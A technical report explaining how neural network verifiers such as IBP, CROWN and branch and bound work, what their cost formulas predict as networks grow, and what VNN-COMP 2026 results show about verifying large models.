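# Extrapolating neural network verification to billion-parameter models

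## What a neural network verifier proves and what it spends

Neural network verification aims to prove statements about trained neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function built in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. Training sets the weights and constants, which together are the network's parameters. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a property and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in a given set. Testing can only check inputs one at a time, but these sets usually contain far more inputs than any test could cover.

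Neural network verification is a young field that still works with small networks. Researchers began verifying non-trivial models only around 2017, according to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019). The largest network in the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition has 138 million parameters, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Frontier-scale models, which are general-purpose models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, are over a thousand times larger.

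### Specifications and verdicts

No verifier can prove that a network recognises cats correctly, because nobody can state that requirement mathematically. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, concludes that researchers must work with narrower properties that they can state exactly. For instance, a collision-avoidance network for aircraft should advise a right turn whenever another aircraft approaches from the left.

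A specification states such a property exactly, as an input set and a condition on the outputs. A network satisfies it if the condition holds for every input in the set. The most studied example is local robustness. For a 28-by-28-pixel grey-scale picture of a handwritten eight, with brightness from 0 to 1, the input set contains every picture that differs from it by at most ε at each pixel. The network gives each of the ten digits a score, and the condition is that the score for "eight" stays above the other nine. The distance ε is called the perturbation radius, and a larger ε makes the claim stronger and harder to prove. The claim is local because it covers only the surroundings of one picture, so robustness around another picture needs a separate proof.

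A proof is useful because attack programs, which search the same set for a picture that the network gets wrong, can miss one that exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a picture of an eight and ε = 0.1. An attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts failed to change the network's answer, but an exhaustive search found a picture within the same radius that the network classified as a two.

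A verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Proved" means no input in the set breaks the condition. "Refuted" comes with a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network once. "Unknown" means the verifier stopped without an answer because its analysis was too coarse or it ran out of time. The competition awards ten points for a correct proof or counterexample, gives nothing for an unknown, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer, so a tool that guesses will score badly.

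A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier always reaches a definite answer if it has enough time; an incomplete one may return "unknown" for a true property however long it runs. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, except that raising the limit produces more answers. On a large network, a complete verifier can need more time than anyone has.

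A verifier's soundness guarantee generally applies to a network that computes with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds at every step. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the guarantee may therefore not cover the deployed network. Similarly, a counterexample very close to the boundary can pass or fail depending on the software that runs the network, so the competition's organisers fixed one software version and one numerical tolerance for 2026. This makes borderline results reproducible but does not settle which are correct.

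### Bounds on a two-input network

The dominant practical approach is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on a network's outputs by passing limits through it layer by layer. Given a picture of an eight, a digit classifier is robust at that picture if the lower limit on its score for "eight" minus its score for each other digit is above zero.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, can each take any value between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. The task is to find what values z can take.

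Interval bound propagation (IBP), the method that needs the least computation, keeps an independent interval for each neuron, meaning each number that a layer computes. Here y₁ and y₂ can each be anything from −2 to 2. Adding the two intervals gives [−4, 4] for z, which is sound but twice as wide as it should be. For z to reach 4, both y₁ and y₂ would have to equal 2, but y₁ = 2 forces x₁ = x₂ = 1, which makes y₂ = 0. IBP misses this because separate intervals don't record how y₁ and y₂ are related.

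In the general rule, Gowal and colleagues write each interval as a midpoint μ and a half-width r. A layer with weights W and constants b turns μ into Wμ + b and r into |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The slack arises because contributions that would cancel in the real network add up in the half-width. But IBP takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method that gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. CROWN bounds each output by linear functions of the original inputs. It starts at the output and substitutes backwards, so z = y₁ + y₂ = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. The x₂ terms cancel, and since x₁ lies between −1 and 1, z lies in [−2, 2], which is its exact range. Finding the extremes of a linear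 function over a box takes almost no computation, because the sign of each input's coefficient determines which end of its range to use.

### One ReLU and a case split

The example so far is linear, and CROWN loses no precision on linear networks. Real networks have nonlinear functions between the layers. A common one is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If we apply a ReLU to y₁, the output becomes w = ReLU(y₁) + y₂.

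The value y₁ ranges from −2 to 2 over the input set, so its ReLU is on for some inputs and off for others, which makes the neuron unstable. A verifier can replace a ReLU that is on for the whole input set with the identity, and one that is off throughout with zero. Only unstable neurons need approximation or a split into cases.

CROWN bounds the graph of an unstable ReLU between two straight lines. For an input y with lower bound l and upper bound u, the upper line is u(y − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line is αy, for any slope α between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between this line and the graph small. Later versions optimise α.

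In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is y₁/2 + 1. Substituting backwards gives w ≤ 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1, which is at most 3. The lower limit is −2 for every choice of α. CROWN therefore gives [−2, 3], while IBP gives [−2, 4]. The true range is [−2, 2].

What these numbers are worth depends on the specification:

- "w never exceeds 3.5": CROWN proves it in one pass, and IBP returns "unknown".
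- "w never exceeds 1.5": the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives w = 2, which refutes it.
- "w never exceeds 2.5": this is true, but neither method can prove it in one pass.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls the last kind of result a false alarm, because the approximation allows a violation that the network cannot produce.

The verifier can prove the property by splitting the problem into two cases. If y₁ is at least zero, the ReLU is on and w = 2x₁ ≤ 2. If y₁ is negative, the ReLU is off and w = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2. Both limits are under 2.5, so the property holds, though the proof takes two calculations because one was not enough. This method, called branch and bound, splits a problem into cases, bounds each one, splits again wherever the bound is too loose, and stops when every case is settled or time runs out. Once every unstable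 ReLU has a fixed state, only linear problems remain, which is why Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) can call the method complete in *Beta-CROWN*.

A verifier can split the input set instead of the neurons. In the example, halving the range of x₁ proves the property for the half where x₁ is negative, since CROWN's upper limit there is 4/3. The other half still has a limit of 8/3 and needs a second split, at x₂ = 0. Input splitting therefore needs three boxes, while the ReLU split needed two cases. The difference is small with two inputs, but a small colour picture has 3,072, and halving the range of each once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes input splitting as inefficient in high dimensions and splits only ReLUs.

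Much of the progress since then has come from reducing the computation each case needs. A split adds a constraint, such as y₁ ≥ 0, that plain bound propagation cannot use when it bounds the other neurons. Wang and colleagues built these constraints into the CROWN pass by adding adjustable multipliers. Their verifier ran up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with conventional linear-programming solvers. *Closing the Loop* (2026) still describes branch and bound combined with this kind of bound propagation, with graphics processors handling many cases in parallel, as the basis of the best complete verifiers.

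### Time, memory and tightness

A verifier uses running time and memory to compute tight bounds. What it can prove about a network of a given size depends on how running time, memory use and the tightness of the bounds change as networks grow.

Running time is roughly the time for one bounding pass multiplied by the number of cases, which can grow exponentially. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) puts the worst case at 2ᵁ for a network with U unstable ReLUs. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect any general method to avoid this kind of growth. Most problems stay far from the worst case, so measurements of how running time grows matter as well as formulas.

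Memory has to hold the weights, CROWN's coefficients and, during branch and bound, the data for many cases at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons whose weights alone take about 4 GB, not counting the verifier's own data.

Looseness is harder to notice than a crash or a timeout, because a loose verifier still runs and returns sound bounds, but those bounds prove less. Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input for some small digit classifiers and compared it with the distances that incomplete verifiers could guarantee. When distance was measured as the largest change to any pixel, the best guarantee was less than half the true distance. At that ratio, if a network is robust up to ε = 0.1, the verifier could prove robustness only up to about 0.05.

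The three quantities also trade off against one another. In one experiment, Tjeng and colleagues computed each neuron's limits for all possible pictures rather than only those within ε of the test picture. The limits were looser, and the average time per picture rose from 3.5 seconds to 58 because the solver had to explore about 650 cases instead of 2. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the calculation between two graphics processors, which roughly halved the memory each one needed, but their method then fell back on IBP for some inner layers. On their deepest test network, the final bounds moved by more than 700 units. A claim that a verifier "scales" to a certain size therefore means little without the time limit and the tightness of the result.

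### Why parameter count misleads

Verification difficulty can't be reliably extrapolated from parameter count alone, as Tjeng and colleagues' timings for handwritten digits at ε = 0.1 show. The table covers two training methods. Adversarial training trains a network on inputs altered by an attack, and certified training includes a verifier's bounds in the training objective to make the finished network easier to verify.

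| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs, average | Average time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Certified | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional | Certified | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Two hidden layers | Adversarial | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer | Certified | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The first two networks have the same architecture and number of parameters, yet one takes nearly forty times as long to verify as the other. The slowest network in the table has 500 ReLUs, about a hundredth as many as the largest. The number of unstable neurons is a better guide to verification time. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) gives a similar rule of thumb, that a network with 1,000 ReLUs of which 100 need splitting is probably easier to verify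 than one with 200 ReLUs that all need splitting. The guide is still imperfect, since one network with about 300 unstable neurons took 46 seconds and another took 312. This may be partly because the verifier could rule out about seven of the nine rival digits in advance on the large network, but none on the 500-ReLU network.

The perturbation radius ε affects how many neurons are unstable, even when the network stays the same. In the two-input example, suppose the input set is centred on x₁ = x₂ = 0.5. With ε = 0.4, y₁ lies between 0.2 and 1.8, so the ReLU is stable. With ε = 0.6, the range becomes −0.2 to 2.2, and the same neuron needs a split. Bunel and colleagues varied ε on one fixed network to create easy and hard test problems.

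The effective input dimension is the number of input values that a specification allows to vary. It can differ between specifications for the same network. The competition's 138-million-parameter image classifier has specifications that allow anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values to change. Some other entries in the competition have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input set and check it piece by piece. For small control networks, *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) found that the number of inputs was the dominant factor in running time.

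Slack accumulates with depth. Loose limits in one layer become the starting point for the next, where they leave more neurons unstable. Tjeng and colleagues found that the gap between guaranteed and true distances widened in deeper networks. Size without depth can be less of a problem. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network whose only hidden layer was the 4 GB layer they describe, which has just over a billion weights. Their experiment measured memory, so it shows that a billion parameters don't by themselves prevent CROWN from running, but not that CROWN can prove anything useful about such a network.

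The type of layer also affects how hard a network is to verify. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so one split removes all the approximation error. Smooth functions stay curved however finely a verifier splits them, so some error remains. Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, add attention layers, which multiply computed quantities by one another. The competition's two image transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Their designers cut them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component, citing the difficulty of verification.

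A frontier-scale model combines several of these difficulties because it is deep, consists largely of attention layers, and was not trained to be easy to verify. Nearly all the measurements come from networks that are small, shallow or specially trained, often all three. Extrapolating to models with hundreds of billions of parameters means estimating from these measurements how much time and memory a proof would take, how loose the bounds would be, and which specifications, if any, they would still be tight enough to prove.

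## What the algorithms' cost formulas predict as networks grow

The most basic evidence about larger networks comes from counting operations. Each verification method performs a known sequence of multiplications and stores a known set of numbers, so anyone can calculate how its computation and memory use grow with a network's width and depth without running an experiment. The formulas apply to networks of any size, including sizes nobody has tried to verify, but they give upper limits, and actual use can be far lower.

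### One bounding pass

In a dense network with m layers of n neurons, every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, so each layer has n² weights. Running the network once (a forward pass) therefore takes mn² multiplications, or ten million for ten layers of 1,000 neurons.

IBP works through the network in the same way but computes two numbers per neuron instead of one, so it needs about twenty million multiplications. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) report that, for networks in general, IBP takes the same order of computation as a forward pass.

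CROWN starts at an output and substitutes backwards through the layers. For each output, it keeps a row of n coefficients, one for each neuron in the current layer. To move back one layer, it multiplies that row by an n-by-n weight matrix, which takes n² multiplications, as many as one layer of the forward pass. Bounding ten outputs from one side therefore takes about as much computation as ten forward passes.

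Most of the computation comes earlier, when CROWN finds lower and upper limits on the input of every ReLU. It needs these limits to draw the two straight lines around each ReLU, and to make them tight it runs a separate backward pass for each hidden neuron. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes an outer loop that moves forward through the layers and an inner loop that runs from the current layer back to the input. For layer k, the inner loop takes n rows back through k layers, which requires kn³ multiplications. Summing from k = 1 to m gives n³m(m + 1)/2, which is the O(m²n³) that Zhang and colleagues derived for CROWN (O notation drops constant factors).

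In the ten-layer example, full CROWN takes 55 billion multiplications for the upper limits and another 55 billion for the lower ones, which equals about 11,000 forward passes. The network has 10,000 neurons, so this is roughly one forward pass per neuron.

CROWN's compute therefore grows faster with parameter count when a network gets deeper than when it gets wider. Doubling the width quadruples the parameters and multiplies CROWN's compute by eight, so compute grows as the parameter count to the power 1.5. Doubling the depth doubles the parameters and quadruples the compute, so compute grows as the square of the parameter count. IBP's compute is proportional to the parameter count in both cases.

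Two shortcuts avoid running a separate pass for each neuron. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for all the hidden neurons and runs CROWN only from the final outputs. Forward linear propagation carries linear functions of the input from layer to layer, so each neuron needs one coefficient for every input value that the specification allows to vary. This takes little computation for a controller with five inputs but a lot for an image with 150,528. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the forward method's time grows linearly with depth instead of quadratically, but its bounds are looser than CROWN's.

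| Method | Approximate cost in forward passes | If width doubles, total cost grows | If depth doubles, total cost grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2 | 4 times | 2 times |
| CROWN-IBP | Number of outputs | 4 times | 2 times |
| Forward linear propagation | Number of varying inputs | 4 times | 2 times |
| Full CROWN | Number of neurons | 8 times | 4 times |

### The worst case for branch and bound

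Branch and bound repeats a bounding calculation for every case, and each split can double the number of cases, up to 2ˢ for s unstable neurons. Ten unstable neurons can produce 1,024 cases. A hundred can produce about 10³⁰, which would take a computer that checked a billion cases a second some 40 trillion years.

A verifier rarely has to build the whole tree, because it drops a case as soon as the bound for that case proves the property. A proof after two splits removes a quarter of the tree. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) also use such proofs to tighten the bounds for other cases. If the property holds whenever neurons A and B are both off, their verifier requires at least one of them to be on in all the remaining cases. They observe that the efficiency of branch and bound depends heavily on how many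 cases the verifier can discard.

A solver can explore far fewer cases than the limit. In Tjeng and colleagues' timings, the small network with certified training had 121 unstable neurons on average, which allows about 2.7 × 10³⁶ cases, but their solver explored about two.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) note in *Out of the Shadows*. A verifier that always finished in polynomial time could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

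This NP-completeness result can't be used to forecast running times, so a typical exponent has to be measured. The proof converts logic formulas into networks so that verifying the network solves the formula. It shows that some ReLU networks are hard to verify, but training may never produce networks like them. It also doesn't establish how fast running time grows for the hard ones. Running times of 2ˢ, 2 to the power √s, and 1.01ˢ are all compatible with NP-completeness, and for s = 1,000 unstable neurons they come to about 10³⁰¹, 3 billion and 21,000 steps.

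### The coefficient matrix

Memory is a more immediate limit than time, because a program that runs out of memory stops. To bound all n neurons in a layer at once, CROWN keeps one row of coefficients for each neuron. When it has worked back to another layer of n neurons, the rows form an n-by-n matrix, which takes 4n² bytes at four bytes per 32-bit number.

A matrix linking two layers of 65,536 neurons each takes 17 GB of memory. VGG16, the competition's image classifier with 138 million parameters, has about 3.2 million neurons (224 × 224 × 64) in each of its first two layers, so the matrix linking them has ten trillion entries and takes about 41 TB. CROWN needs one matrix for the lower bounds and another for the upper bounds, which doubles the memory in both cases.

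In a dense network, this matrix is the same size as one layer's weight matrix. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore model peak memory as (d + C)h² numbers, for d layers of width h and C coefficient matrices in memory at once. If C stays small, a machine that can store a few copies of the weights can also store the coefficient matrices. Convolutional layers apply the same small filters at every position in an image, so their coefficient matrices can be far larger than their filters. VGG16's second layer has 36,864 filter weights, but its full coefficient matrix has ten trillion entries. For such networks, memory depends much more on the number of neurons than on the number of parameters.

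Nearly all of those ten trillion entries are zero, because each neuron in VGG16's second layer takes input from only 576 neurons (3 × 3 positions across 64 channels). *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that stores only the coefficients inside these windows, which cuts the 41 TB to about 7.4 GB. The omitted entries are exactly zero, so leaving them out does not loosen the bounds.

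The saving shrinks as CROWN works further back. When a window of width W passes back through a convolution, its width becomes (W − 1) × stride + filter width, where the stride is the step between neighbouring filter positions. With 3-by-3 filters and a stride of one, windows grow from 3 to 5 to 7. Each pooling layer, which shrinks the picture inside the network, roughly doubles the width. Applying this rule from VGG16's last convolutional layer back to its first gives a window of 194 × 194 positions out of 224 × 224. That last layer has only about 100,000 neurons, but storing all their windows would take up to 1 TB. The edge of the picture cuts some windows short, which reduces the total somewhat.

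ReLUs also undo the memory saving that convolutions allow. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a convolution's coefficients repeat from one position to the next, so a verifier can at first store each filter once. Passing back through a ReLU layer multiplies each coefficient by a slope specific to one neuron, so the coefficients no longer repeat and the verifier must store every coefficient in every window separately.

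The remaining work can be split into batches of rows, because no row depends on any other row in the same layer. A full row for VGG16's first layer takes about 13 MB, so a graphics processor with 80 GB could hold roughly 6,000 rows and process all 3.2 million in about 500 batches. Batching doesn't change the number of multiplications or, in exact arithmetic, the bounds. It does take longer, because the processor handles the batches one after another and has to reread the weights for each.

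Singh and colleagues' program Scepter combines window storage, batching and code tailored to each architecture. On one 80 GB graphics processor, it ran DeepPoly, a method whose bounds are as tight as CROWN's, on all 13.6 million neurons of VGG16 within a limit of 1,000 seconds. None of the other DeepPoly programs they tested finished a network with more than about 968,000 neurons. The perturbation radius was only 0.000075, but the run shows that the 41 TB figure applies only to naive storage.

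### What cheaper intermediate bounds give up

A verifier can also reduce the number of rows. If a quick IBP pass shows that a neuron is stable, tightening the bounds on its input would not change the result, so Müller and colleagues skip the backward pass for that neuron. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar check, which skips CROWN wherever IBP is already exact. Neither check loosens the final bounds, but the savings depend on how many neurons are stable, and if none are, the verifier has to run every pass.

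CROWN-IBP goes further and uses the IBP limits for every hidden neuron, so only the rows for the final outputs remain. Müller and colleagues compared it with GPUPoly, their implementation of DeepPoly, on 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits. The table shows how many of the correctly classified pictures each method proved robust and its median time per picture.

| Network | Training | Radius | Correctly classified | Proved by CROWN-IBP | Proved by GPUPoly |
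|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 3,010 neurons | Ordinary | 0.03 | 9,844 | 0 (0.13 ms) | 7,291 (9.1 ms) |
| Convolutional, 88,000 neurons | Ordinary | 0.03 | 9,901 | 0 (0.30 ms) | 8,885 (266 ms) |
| Convolutional, 48,000 neurons | Certified | 0.3 | 9,703 | 5,312 (0.22 ms) | 8,809 (0.54 ms) |
| Convolutional, 176,000 neurons | Certified, with CROWN-IBP | 0.3 | 9,820 | 9,332 (0.19 ms) | 9,338 (2.9 ms) |

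The shortcut's cost formula looks favourable for large networks, but the method proved nothing on the two networks with ordinary training, where it ran up to 900 times faster than the full method. It matched the full method only on a network trained using the same shortcut.

### How looseness compounds with depth

IBP computes half-widths as |W|r, which drops the minus signs from the weights W, and the resulting loss of precision multiplies with every further layer.

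In the two-input example, the first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, so its weights are ((1, 1), (1, −1)). Applying the same layer again gives (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ and (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Every pair of layers thus doubles the inputs, and after 2k layers the true half-width is 2ᵏ times the original. IBP doubles the half-width at every layer, so its half-width is 4ᵏ times the original, which is 2ᵏ times too wide. With inputs between −1 and 1 and 20 layers, the true outputs lie between −1,024 and 1,024, but IBP computes bounds of −1,048,576 and 1,048,576, an interval 1,024 times too wide.

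Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the general rule that IBP's widths grow like ρ to the power of the depth, where ρ is the spectral radius of |W|. This is roughly the factor by which |W| stretches a vector each time it is applied, after many applications. In the example, ρ is 2, but the true width grows by a factor of only √2 per layer on average.

Wider layers can make this much worse. For any n that is a power of two, there is an n-by-n table of ones and minus ones, called a Hadamard matrix, that multiplies every input by n when applied twice. IBP multiplies the half-width by n at each layer, or n² over two layers, so its intervals end up n times too wide. With 1,024 neurons per layer, two layers make the intervals 1,024 times too wide, which took 20 layers with two neurons. Slack may grow more slowly in practice, because trained weights need not cancel this neatly.

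CROWN has none of this slack in a linear network of any depth, because it keeps the signs as it substitutes backwards. Nonlinear layers reintroduce the slack. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(y) for the same y between −2 and 2, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, so the result is always zero. To find an upper limit, CROWN replaces the first ReLU with its upper line, y/2 + 1, and the second with its lower line. With the default slope of 1 for the lower line, the difference is 1 − y/2, which can reach 2, no better than IBP's limit. The best possible slope, 1/2, still leaves a limit of 1. A method that approximates each neuron separately cannot use the fact that the two ReLUs are always equal.

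These errors compound from layer to layer. For a ReLU whose input ranges from l to u, the upper line passes u|l|/(u + |l|) above the true value at zero. If slack from earlier layers doubles both l and u, this gap also doubles, and the larger error carries into the next layer. Neurons that become unstable add new gaps. Errors from approximating smooth functions and attention layers can compound in the same way.

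No general formula gives the rate, because it depends on the weights and on which neurons are unstable. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin mixed methods by falling back to IBP for some inner layers, the bounds of a six-layer digit classifier shifted by more than 700 units, while those of a four-layer classifier of the same width shifted by only about 4 to 6. Two networks are too few to establish a growth law, but the jump is what one would expect if errors multiply instead of adding up.

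### Constants and unstable neurons

The formulas are most useful for finding the dominant term. In full CROWN, this term is the number of neurons that need their own backward pass, so skipping stable neurons saves more time than modestly speeding up each pass. In branch and bound, the number of cases dominates once more than a few dozen neurons need splitting. In the worst case, a processor 1,000 times faster could handle only ten more splits in the same time.

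But the formulas leave out constant factors, which vary widely. GPUPoly ran between 190 and 68,000 times faster than an earlier DeepPoly program for CPUs, with equally tight bounds. Scepter was on average 6.6 times faster than GPUPoly on the networks that both could finish. These speedups came from better hardware and better programming, and all three programs have the same worst-case cost formula, O(m²n³).

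Such factors can determine whether a verifier completes a proof in time. Singh and colleagues tested Scepter and an established bounding library on the same 80 stability properties of a drone controller, with the same input-splitting procedure and a limit of 25 seconds per property. Scepter processed about five times as many pieces of the input set per second and settled all 80 properties, while the library settled 12.

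The formulas also don't predict how many neurons will be unstable. Müller and colleagues' comparison includes two six-layer convolutional networks, one with 48,000 neurons and one with 88,000. GPUPoly took about 500 times as long on the larger one, even though that network was tested with a much smaller perturbation radius. The architectures differ somewhat, but the most likely explanation is training. Certified training tends to leave few neurons unstable, so on the smaller network GPUPoly could skip most of the passes that the formula counts. How many neurons stay unstable as ordinary networks grow has to be measured, and the formula for branch and bound grows exponentially with that number.

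## What seven years of verification competitions show about size

Running verifiers on trained networks can show what the formulas for required computation leave out. The annual VNN-COMP competition has produced a large public record of such runs since 2020. This record is observational because the organisers did not enlarge networks step by step while keeping the training, the input set and the time limit fixed. A large network that tools verify quickly may therefore be easy for reasons unrelated to its size.

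### Rules that limit size

A competition instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Research groups and companies choose all three when they propose a benchmark, which is a set of related instances. The time limits within a benchmark should add up to at most six hours, although two benchmarks exceeded this in 2026. Proposers therefore have to choose between more instances and more time for each. The VGG16 benchmark has 18 instances with an average limit of 20 minutes. A benchmark of much smaller image classifiers, trained on the CIFAR-100 image dataset, has 200 instances with a limit of 100 seconds each.

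The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines. Each team picks one of three types that cost about the same, and the largest graphics processor available has 24 GB of memory. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists the same three machines that teams could choose from in 2026. A model with 100 billion 32-bit weights takes 400 GB to store, so the competition could not include a frontier-scale model however good verifiers became. The size of the largest competition network therefore partly reflects the organisers' budget.

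### Large networks, few varying inputs

The table shows six of the 2026 benchmarks, with figures from Ladner and colleagues. The last three columns give the results of α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN with branch and bound and won the competition in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
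| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ACAS Xu aircraft controllers | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |

Proposers paired their largest networks with either very few varying inputs or very few instances. This probably explains why large networks look easier to verify than medium-sized ones when judged by parameter count alone.

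Each image-generator network generates a picture of a car on a road and then estimates how far away the car is. Its five inputs are the requested distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A verifier has to follow a whole picture through the network, but it can split the five-dimensional input set.

The lattice networks are less complex than their parameter counts suggest. A lattice network consists of several parallel calculations, which the proposer rearranged into one dense network because many tools can read only that format. Many of the resulting weights are zero. SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs without computing guaranteed bounds, gave the right answer on all 32 instances. The networks have two inputs, so sampling can find the right answer without proving it.

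These lattice networks are still useful because they come in eight sizes with the same input set, the closest thing in the table to a controlled series. The largest size has almost 4,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. α,β-CROWN took 1.0 seconds to prove the first instance, on one of the smallest networks, and 7.5 seconds to prove one on the largest. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, took 2.7 and 441 seconds on the same two instances. Time grew about 7-fold with α,β-CROWN and 165-fold with CORA, so even this series can't give a growth rate for verification in general, only for a particular tool.

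The number of varying inputs doesn't show how far each input may vary. In the MetaRoom benchmark, networks with up to 7.4 million parameters classify pictures from an indoor camera, and all 5,376 input values can change. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 instances. But the input sets cover only the changes caused by moving the camera about a hundredth of a millimetre or turning it a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

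Verifiers can fail on much smaller networks when many input values can vary. In a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers with at most 1.8 million parameters, up to about 12,000 input values can vary. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and no tool proved any of the other nine. An aerospace benchmark lets 1.2 million input values vary, more than any other benchmark, on a network with 1.8 million parameters. Several tools solved all six instances, but only by finding counterexamples.

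### VGG16

Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University proposed the VGG16 benchmark in 2022 to bring larger networks into the competition. Four years later, its network is still the competition's largest.

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG16 instances in 2026. At least one of the proofs covers changes to the whole picture, meaning all three colour values of every pixel. Ladner and colleagues don't list the number of changed values or the perturbation radius for each instance, so the perfect score doesn't show how robust VGG16 is. A proof for changes far too small to see earns the same ten points as a proof for visible ones.

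α,β-CROWN took between 9 and 26 seconds on 15 of the 18 instances and between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds on the other three. The network was the same every time, so this 40- to 120-fold difference must come from the specifications and the pictures they start from. Those three instances were also hard for the other tools. Vibecheck, a verifier written largely by an AI coding model, proved one of them, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved none.

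The result also depends on the time limit. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN would have scored 15 out of 18 instead of 18. Its three slowest proofs used most of the 20 minutes that the benchmark allows on average, so slightly harder specifications on the same network could time out.

### The vision transformers

The two vision transformers have less than a thousandth of VGG16's parameters, but α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of their 200 instances. Each specification lets every colour value change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale.

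Transformers may well be harder to verify, but this comparison can't establish it, because the proposers picked the instances in different ways. Bak randomly chose the pictures and the pixels to change. The transformer benchmark's proposers first ran a strong attack, with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and discarded every picture for which it found a counterexample. They also discarded pictures that a CROWN-like method could easily prove robust. Neither method could settle the remaining instances, so one would expect a lower solve rate.

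ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported much better results, with all 200 instances proved in less than 1.5 seconds each. The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so a tool loses points for a false "proved" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The proposers had removed the pictures for which their attack found a counterexample, and no tool found one for the rest, so a program that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200 out of 200. The proposers warn that their benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers.

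This has already happened on the same benchmark. Brix and colleagues report that the 2024 version of Marabou, another verifier, gave unsound answers on the transformers. It passed the problem to a commercial optimisation program, which could find no counterexample where one should have existed. The α,β-CROWN team discovered the fault.

No comparable finding exists against ACT's transformer results, but the organisers penalised ten of its answers on other benchmarks in 2026. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, ACT proved 35 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. Until someone checks the 200 proofs independently, 123 is the safer estimate of what verifiers can do on these transformers.

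### What the overall solve rate measures

In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances (94%) in the regular track, the larger of the competition's two divisions. This might suggest that verification is close to solved for networks of the sizes used in the competition.

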